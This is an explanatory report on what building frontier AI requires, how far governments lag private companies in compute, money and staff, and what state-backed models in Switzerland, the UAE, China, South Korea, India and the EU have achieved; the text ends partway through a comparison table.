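# Governments, private companies and frontier AI: who can build it, and whether states could seize it

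## What does building frontier AI take, and what would seizing it mean?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Most people encounter these models through chat assistants, and companies increasingly use them to write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few organisations can produce them repeatedly. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best-resourced of these frontier developers at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. All five are private in the sense that no state owns them.

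Governments buy from frontier AI companies, regulate them and lag behind them in building models. In February 2026 the US Department of War and Anthropic fell out publicly. The department wanted changes to Anthropic's terms of service and threatened to compel them under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defence orders priority. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the essayist jhallard, who had spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, saw the dispute as the start of a long negotiation over who controls the technology. What a state could gain from negotiation or force depends on what goes into building a model.

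### The inputs

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure the total for a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Compute comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are housed by the thousand in data centres that power, connect and cool them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, says the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. According to jhallard, AI companies resemble heavy industry partly because their assets include grid capacity and on-site gas turbines to power these chips.

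Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and services used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational supply of AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. Other organisations use a great deal of compute without leading the field, so having chips is not enough to become a frontier developer.

Data means the text, code, images and audio that developers collect from the internet, commission from human workers or generate with other models. Raw data is of limited use, so staff remove duplicates, filter out harmful or private material and decide how much of each kind of data to include. Algorithms are the methods that turn the data into a capable model: the design of the network, the training procedure and the order in which the data arrives. A clever algorithm can save a lot of compute, but Epoch AI points out that testing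 whether it still works at a larger scale also takes compute. This limits how far a team with little compute can get on ideas alone.

Researchers supply ideas and judgement, and much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people and teams hold but documents do not capture. Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Examples in *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on workplace knowledge, include the reasons behind design decisions, the memory of past failures and a team's conventions.

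*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the sociologist Harry Collins's classification of tacit knowledge to AI research. Relational tacit knowledge consists of details that authors leave out because they assume readers know the earlier work. Somatic tacit knowledge is a practitioner's feel for the job, such as sensing from a training log that something is wrong. Collective tacit knowledge consists of a research community's shared habits, such as its training tricks. Li and colleagues built a software agent to recover what papers omit, and gave it the code of related papers, the results of its own trial runs and the patterns common to clusters of similar projects. On 40 recent papers, the performance of its reconstructions differed from that of the official code by about 10 per cent on average. So some tacit knowledge can be recovered by trial and error. But these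 were published papers with plenty of related open code, and the team's definition of "tacit" covers only what such resources can recover. An outsider trying to reconstruct a frontier developer's unpublished methods would have much less information to work from.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying competitive costs far more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

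The last input is an organisation that can repeatedly turn the other inputs into new models. It has to decide which experiments get chips, and when to stop experimenting and commit to a design. jhallard maintains that no settled recipe exists, that luck plays a large part, and that success makes further success easier. Users of a good product generate training data for the next one. Revenue attracts investment, which buys compute and talent. A better coding model speeds up the programmers building its replacement. This is one insider's account, which outsiders cannot easily check, but the way developers spend their compute fits it fairly well.

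### How one model came into being

Companies seldom publish how they make their best models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 family of models, so outsiders can follow each step. The largest version has 32 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training that set the strength of the connections inside its network. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Olmo 3 is much smaller than models at or near the frontier, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion weights, but its developers went through the usual stages.

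The first step was to assemble the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of about nine trillion tokens, or word fragments, of cleaned text, and a training mixture of roughly six trillion drawn from it. This step depended more on labour and judgement than on chips.

In pre-training, the model works through the mixture, predicting what comes next, while the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes large amounts of compute, electricity and data. The Olmo team ran 512 Nvidia H100 chips for nine and a half days and then 1,024 for another 35, including crashes and restarts. Two short stages followed. In one, the team trained two copies of the model in parallel on text chosen to improve mathematics, code and factual answers, then merged them. In the other, it used long documents to prepare the model for long inputs. All this took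 about 47 days and produced a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to answer a request.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The team trained it first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, which rewards good solutions to problems. This took about nine days because the researchers repeated each step under different settings before choosing among them. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but much more human work. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests at this stage, which matters a good deal to a government that wants different refusals, or none.

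Testing continues throughout development. The Olmo researchers wanted to settle design questions using small trial models, which need less compute, but small models often do no better than chance on hard tasks, and noise hides the differences between them. So the researchers grouped related tasks, devised substitute measures and dropped some of the noisiest tests. This work mainly takes expertise, plus some compute to run the trials.

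To deploy a finished model, the developer connects it to an interface, filters and tools, then either serves it from data centres or lets anyone download the weights. Models with downloadable weights, such as Olmo 3, are called open-weight. Serving a model uses chips and electricity for every request. Epoch AI estimates that of the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent in 2025, about $2.7 billion went on compute for answering users and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development. These figures are based on press reports of the company's projections.

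At $2 per chip-hour, 56 days on the cluster cost $2.75 million. Ettinger and colleagues warn that the 56 days cover only applying their best recipe, not the research that could have made the work take longer. Low figures for other models need the same caution. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives $5.576 million for training the base of R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about $294,000 for its reinforcement learning. The $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs.

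AI developers appear to spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins.

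### Use, change and succession

A state that wants frontier AI may want any of three things. It may want to use an existing model, for example to analyse intelligence or search for flaws in software. It may want to be able to change that model, by removing its refusals or adding specialist skills. Or it may want to be able to build the model's successors, year after year.

jhallard describes government pressure as a ladder of access, direction and control, which nearly matches. The fit is loosest at the top. Control of a company is a legal condition, and a state could own every share and still fail to produce the next model.

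Being able to use a model does not give a government the means to build its successor, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the weights fill 60.8 GiB, less than many laptops can store, and the model runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. Any government can therefore use it. Governments can also change it, and OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, until it stops refusing harmful requests. To see how far such changes might go, the company fine-tuned copies for biological and cyber tasks using its own advanced training tools, which do not come with the download.

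Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, equivalent to one H100 chip running for about 240 years. OpenAI describes the pre-training data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, and nobody could reassemble the dataset from that description. The model file contains no record of failed experiments. The model's knowledge stops at June 2024, and a government that wanted a better model would have to find new data, methods and people itself.

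The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's data, code, training logs and intermediate versions along with its weights. A state with a suitable cluster could use these to reproduce Olmo 3. It would learn a lot in the process and be in a better position than if it had only the weights, but it would still have to work out how to build the next model. For this reason, jhallard calls the capture of an existing model "a depreciating asset", because its value falls as competitors release better ones.

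The same limit applies to distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself surpass the best one. It can take little data, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system.

### The ways to get it

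States have seven broad ways of going after these things. The right-hand column gives what each could bring in principle.

| Way | What the state does | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A public body, or a team that the state funds and directs, trains a model. | Use, change and successors, if the team reaches the frontier |
| Buy | The state pays a developer for access to a model or for a copy of it. | Use, and whatever changes the seller accepts |
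| Regulate | The state sets general rules for how developers train, release or secure models. | Limits on what developers do, but no model |
| Compel | The state orders a company to supply, change or withhold a product while ownership stays private. | Use, and perhaps a specified change |
| Nationalise | The state transfers ownership of a company or its assets to itself. | Use and change; successors if the organisation goes on working |
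| Steal | The state's agents copy weights, code or research secrets without the owner's consent. | Use and change from weights; help towards successors from secrets |
| Capture by force | Soldiers or armed agents seize data centres, chips or staff, at home or abroad. | Hardware, and use if the weights survive |

A government can combine building its own frontier AI with buying, compelling or nationalising private projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask how a centralised American project would bring in existing private ones, and any answer would involve such a combination. They also treat protecting model weights and protecting algorithmic secrets as separate problems. They are separate because someone who steals the weights does not learn how to train a better model. A state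 may prefer to increase its control gradually, through contracts, shares, licences and security rules, without ever taking a company over. This gradual approach is usually called soft nationalisation. How far a government may lawfully go depends on its statutes and courts.

A common claim in debates about frontier AI is that private firms out-innovate governments. This means that firms find better methods and turn them into better models, and would still do so if a public laboratory had the same chips and money. Without that last condition, the claim means little more than that organisations with more resources build better models.

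The other claim is that states could take what they cannot build. jhallard starts from a strong version of this claim, that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law, invoke emergency powers and requisition whatever it considers critical. To seize and use a single set of weights, a state needs access to the file and the chips to run it. To produce successors, it would also need the people who know how to make the next model to keep working under a new owner, or it would have to replace them. The two claims are in tension here, because the more a company's advantage lies in its people and how they work together, the less a government gains by seizing everything else.

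## How far are governments behind private companies?

In 2019 the most powerful AI computer in the world was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had nearly 28,000 Nvidia chips, and scientists in many fields shared it. Companies have since built much larger machines and now produce nearly all notable new models. The size of the gap depends on which input is measured, and for compute it also depends on whether one counts the chips a government owns or the chips it could gain access to.

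### Compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts the world's AI supercomputers by owner. It draws on company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and other public sources, and covers 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each could train large models and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The paper classes a machine as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or a university did, and mixed if it was jointly owned or was a private project that received more than a quarter of its funding from a government.

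In Epoch AI's dataset, private owners held less than 40 per cent of total performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15. Public capacity grew throughout this period, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew 1.8 times a year while private capacity grew 2.7 times. At those rates, public capacity would grow about 34-fold in six years and private capacity nearly 390-fold.

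The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments usually announce their machines but companies often don't disclose theirs, so Pilz and colleagues think they may have understated the shift to private ownership. The percentages are rough, but better coverage would probably raise the private share.

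*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates from chip sales that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese customers own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips, but the estimate does not separate the Chinese state from Chinese companies.

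That leaves a little under a quarter for everyone else. Epoch AI does not split this share by sector, but most of it probably belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. It also includes xAI, businesses that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. So governments outside China must own well under a quarter of the total, though nobody has published a 2026 figure to replace the 15 per cent.

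However, ownership is a poor guide to who can train a model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, so on ownership alone, Anthropic might well rank below the US Department of Energy. Governments can rent chips too, and these figures will count those chips as private. The obstacle is then cost, and Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academic researchers.

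It is more useful to compare how much compute each organisation has. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought) about 600,000. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. The largest known public-sector machine in March 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had 22 per cent of the performance of xAI's Colossus, which ran 200,000 chips of roughly H100 class, so it was equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. At the end of that year SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five developers, was using about 14 times as much.

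Classified machines could change the comparison. Armies and intelligence agencies may own clusters that no public dataset lists, and Chinese owners stopped reporting to the Top500 in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. A secret cluster the size of El Capitan is plausible, but one as large as the biggest company sites would be much harder to hide because of the electricity it would need. According to Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026), the computing equipment at the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 on average, and Frontier, another of the US government's largest machines, needs about 40. (Another Epoch AI page ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts, while the November ranking puts it second, at 946. Both sites belong to companies.) A hidden public project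 at the frontier would also need several hundred thousand chips from a handful of suppliers, and analysts follow those suppliers' sales closely, so such a project is unlikely, though possible.

### How long a public machine would take

A simple formula turns these differences in size into time:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a common assumption is 40 per cent. This section assumes a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what outside estimates gave for the largest training runs of mid-2025. Those estimates are now more than a year old.

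A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them at 40 per cent utilisation perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, so the run takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. With 200,000 chips it takes about ten weeks.

The same calculation works for real machines. Pilz and colleagues give Colossus a peak speed of 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and El Capitan's is 22 per cent of that. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI projected a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The last column adjusts for the age of the FLOP estimate. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, so one more year of growth at that rate would raise the estimate to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

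| Machine | Owner | Peak speed (FLOP a second) | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Hypothetical | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 4 years | 17 years |
| El Capitan | US government | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months | 3.8 years |
| Colossus | xAI | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| Colossus 2 (projected) | xAI | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 10 days | 6 weeks |

El Capitan is closer to the frontier than the ownership figures might suggest. It could in principle complete one of the largest training runs of mid-2025 if every other user gave it up for most of a year. Some leading models train for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so El Capitan would need about three times as long for the mid-2025 run. Companies would have moved on to larger runs by then, and a run one year newer would occupy El Capitan for nearly four years.

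The calculation also overstates what El Capitan could do. It assumes that El Capitan would reach the same utilisation as a company's purpose-built training cluster, and it leaves out experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which implies that all the work together takes about ten times as much compute as the final runs. El Capitan would need more than nine years for that, even at the mid-2025 scale. Companies have the computing capacity for this work. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest private machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

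### Models

The gap in finished models is wider than the gap in compute. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing them for advances in performance, historical significance or frequent citation. As of February 2026, the list for 2025 had 95 models. Industry produced 87 (91.6 per cent), collaborations between companies and universities produced five, academia alone produced one and other organisations produced two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the three most prolific developers, released 42 between them.

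The list has no category for government. A national laboratory's model would presumably count as "other", so at most a couple of the year's notable models could have come directly from a state body. State money is harder to trace, because it can reach a model through a university or a company. Tsinghua University, a public institution in Beijing, contributed to four of the models, at least three of them with a partner outside academia, since academia produced only one model by itself. The list also leaves out secret models, and a model can be notable without being near the frontier. The list measures who publishes influential models, which is only loosely related to who could build the best one.

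Industry's dominance is fairly recent. According to a study that Pilz and colleagues cite, academic institutions produced about 65 per cent of large-scale machine-learning models in 2012 and 10 per cent in 2023.

Companies also disclose less about their models than they used to, so government teams and other public researchers can learn less from them. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the year's 95 notable models and released it as open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or how long training took for several of their largest models.

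### Money and people

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Much of this money goes on data centres and their chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent.

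Public budgets are tiny by comparison, even in countries that take AI seriously. UKRI, the main public funder of research in the United Kingdom, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, its largest area of investment. That is £400 million a year, or about half a billion dollars. The four companies plan to spend more than a thousand times as much. The comparison is unfair in some ways. UKRI pays for research, while the companies' data centres also run search engines, advertising and cloud services for other businesses. Britain also has other AI budgets, including up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit and more than £1.5 billion for public computing infrastructure. Even if the government spent all of that in a single year, on top of UKRI's £400 million, the four companies would still spend about 200 times as much.

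The difference also shows in single machines. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive government machines that Pilz and colleagues found, cost about $600 million each.

Governments are spending more on AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Such projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. But Epoch AI notes that companies, not states, appear to own most of these government-backed projects. Part of the public spending on AI therefore increases the private share of compute.

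Pay limits whom governments can hire. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the specialists who test AI models could easily earn more at a private company. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he describes the aim as attracting talented people for "tours of duty", which implies that most of them will leave.

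Budgets give some idea of how many specialists each side can afford. Anthropic spent an estimated $9.7 billion in 2025, of which about $2.9 billion went to salaries and everything else besides compute. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the best-resourced government body of its kind, has £66 million a year. That is about a thirtieth of the $2.9 billion, and it has to cover more than salaries.

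Some leading researchers take government jobs despite the lower pay. Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the American testing centre. The British institute's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Governments have assembled small, strong teams, but a frontier developer needs far more people and needs them to stay.

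### Testing other people's models

A government that cannot build a frontier model may still be able to examine one, for example by checking whether it helps with cyberattacks or whether users can get around its refusals. This takes specialists, some compute and the developer's cooperation, but no training run. Governments come closest to the companies in this work, and the United Kingdom is ahead of the United States.

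The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the government's £1.5 billion of computing infrastructure. Developers give it access to leading models before release, and the department says it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, November 2026) put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate the Olmo 3 team used to estimate its training cost, $10 million would rent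 about 570 H100s for a year and leave nothing for staff.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a slightly smaller gap, with AISI receiving almost six times as much money as CAISI and employing more than three times as many people. The estimates probably differ because Transformer counts a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, that the Associated Press seems to leave out.

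CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has stood in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will let politics or industry influence the centre's findings. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

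The documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISSI found. CAISSI may have found some too, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and it may pass findings to developers privately. Transformer reports that CAISSI's testing continues and that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. Money and staff numbers probably explain part of the difference in the two bodies' published results, and political support much of the rest.

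The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would raise the centre's budget to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the hearing that the centre needs closer to $100 million, which would put it slightly ahead of AISI. More money would not give the centre any power over the companies, since no law obliges developers or other federal agencies to act on its findings. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, and sees models before release through agreements with their developers.

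## What have states built themselves?

Several governments have paid for models of their own. An early large attempt was BLOOM, trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The company Hugging Face coordinated the roughly 1,000 volunteer researchers who built it. BLOOM had 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and covered 46 languages. Training used 384 Nvidia chips for nearly four months, under a public computing grant worth roughly €3 million. In a Stanford comparison later that year, BLOOM did worse than GPT-3, which was then two years old.

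Later projects divide the work between state and industry in different ways. Public laboratories train the models in Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and some of those in China. South Korea and India mostly lend chips and money to private companies, and the European Union funds consortia of universities and firms.

Many of the comparisons below use GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25 per cent. Leading developers usually report results on a subset called GPQA Diamond. Scores on the subset and the full test are not directly comparable, but the gaps in scores below are mostly too large for that to matter.

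### Switzerland

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, direct Apertus together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They introduced it on 2 September 2025 as Switzerland's first large-scale open multilingual model (EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, *Apertus*, 2025). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano. The larger version took about six million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at the $2 an hour that the Olmo team assumed, excluding salaries and experiments.

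A rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about one-eightieth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumed earlier for the largest runs of mid-2025, and the results reflect it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 30.6 per cent on GPQA for the larger Apertus, barely above guessing, and 59.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size released nine months earlier. GPT-5, the leading private model that month, scored about 86 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

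On 24 July 2026 ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released Apertus 1.5. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that they continued training the old models instead of starting again, giving the larger one another two trillion tokens. It gained image and audio understanding and became much better at following instructions. Its GPQA score rose only to 32.1 per cent, and fell to 30.1 when the researchers switched on its "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Google's Gemma 4, with less than half as many weights, reached 72.1 per cent in the same tests.

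Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027, and training has begun. In Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, project co-lead Imanol Schlag says it will be the largest model that the project's own infrastructure can train. That size limit is fairly low, because its supercomputer, Alps, has only a little over 10,000 Nvidia chips of the relevant kind. A machine of that size would need about four years to complete one of the largest training runs of mid-2025.

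### The United Arab Emirates

Two state bodies in Abu Dhabi build models. The Technology Innovation Institute, part of the emirate's government research council, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The institute trained the model, which has 180 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. It topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored about 70 per cent, level with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from the year before and well short of GPT-4's 86. The institute then turned to smaller models. The largest Falcon 3 model has 10 billion weights, the largest Falcon-H1 has 34 billion, and Falcon-H1R, released in January 2026, has 7 billion.

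The other body is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), whose Institute of Foundation Models makes the K2 series (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The institute made the first K2 Think, described in *K2-Think* (2025), by further training an existing base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It then trained its own base model. *K2-V2* (2025) claims that this model, after a simple round of post-training, was comparable to DeepSeek V3.1, which a private Chinese company had released four months earlier. In January 2026 the university, the Emirati company G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras launched K2 Think V2, which is built on that base model. *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, calls it the first "fully sovereign" reasoning model.

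K2 Horizon, a set of six models, followed on 3 September 2026. The largest has 375 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model cheaper to run. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives the largest model 31 points on its Intelligence Index in *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. The index combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led it in early September with 53 points.

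The 22-point gap is only a rough guide, because Artificial Analysis revises the index and the 31 may come from a different version. Revisions can change scores a lot. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports a score of 57 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 at its launch in July, but by late September its score was 44. The institute's own table, in IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, doesn't settle the size of the gap, because it uses Artificial Analysis's scores for rival models where possible and the institute's own test results for the rest.

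### China

China offers the cleanest comparison between public and private developers, since both work under the same export controls and recruit from the same universities.

China's public laboratories started early. In April 2021 Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei presented PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with 200 billion weights. They trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes it one of the few projects here that did not depend on Nvidia. Two months later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), backed by the science ministry and the city government, announced WuDao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3, but used only a fraction of them at a time. Few outsiders could test it, so its size is weak evidence of its ability.

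Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, has come closest to the frontier since then. Its Intern-S1, released in July 2025, scored about 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond in the laboratory's own tests, against 88 for xAI's Grok 4, which came out the same month. However, the laboratory built Intern-S1 from Qwen3, a language model that Alibaba had already trained and released. It added a vision component and trained the result on a further five trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. In February 2026 the laboratory released a successor, Intern-S1-Pro, with about a trillion weights.

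The private companies overtook all three laboratories in general models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud company, and Moonshot is a start-up founded in 2023. The state owns none of them, though the Communist Party can influence them in other ways. In November 2025, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally*, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, behind only GPT-5, and DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp scored 57. Kimi K3 took third place in July 2026, and no Chinese state laboratory has a record comparable to these companies'.

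The laboratories did contribute to this, though. Tang Jie, who led the WuDao project, co-founded the model developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), and Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin also worked on WuDao. BAAI's ideas have also spread abroad. Xu and colleagues name its Emu3 model as one of two whose approach they followed in teaching Apertus to handle images. A public laboratory can therefore matter a great deal to a country's AI industry in ways that model rankings don't measure, even if it never produces the best model.

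### South Korea and India

South Korea is running a contest to build "sovereign" AI models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams (LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage) to support with chips, data and money for staff. The target is 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, and the ministry eliminates teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. The entry from Naver, the country's largest internet company, used a component from Alibaba's Qwen and failed the originality test. The ministry later added another start-up, Motif Technologies.

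LG's K-EXAONE came first in the January round. It has 236 billion weights, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Artificial Analysis gave it 32 points, less than two-thirds of the score of the leader at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had about 50. However, the ministry uses its own tests to judge progress towards the 95 per cent target.

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission subsidises chips for companies and universities. The largest early allocation, 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months, went to the start-up Sarvam AI. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions reports that the state may take a small stake in Sarvam in return. At a summit in February 2026, Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion weights, trained on 12 trillion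 tokens. Sarvam reports that the model scored about 79 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 94 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, showed a 17-billion-weight model at the same summit.

### The European Union

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres and a budget of €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU. Charles University in Prague leads it. The consortium wants to cover every official EU language and uses the EU's shared supercomputers. Its early releases were test models with about two billion weights.

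EuroLLM, a separate EU-backed project with a similar name, has got further. In December 2025 the universities and companies behind it released a model with 22 billion weights, trained on about four trillion tokens on Nvidia chips in Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. In tests by Xu and colleagues it scored 32.1 per cent on GPQA, the same as a version of Apertus 1.5 more than three times its size.

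The EU's larger effort is in hardware. The European Commission plans up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and wants to mobilise €20 billion for them. At the 40 per cent utilisation used earlier, one gigafactory could complete a mid-2025 frontier training run in about five months, and a run one year newer in about 20 months. That would give European developers enough computing power to reach the 2025 frontier, but they would also need a capable team and effective training methods.

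### The cases compared

The last column of the table compares each result with a leading private model of about the same date. Dashes mark missing figures, and costs cover computing only.

| Model and date | Directed by | Chips and cost | Size and training data | Result beside a private model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, April 2021 | Pengcheng Laboratory and Huawei | 2,048 Huawei chips; cost – | 200bn weights; 1.1 terabytes of text | No common test with GPT-3 |
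| WuDao 2.0, June 2021 | BAAI | – | 1.75tn weights; 4.9 terabytes of text and images | No independent comparison |
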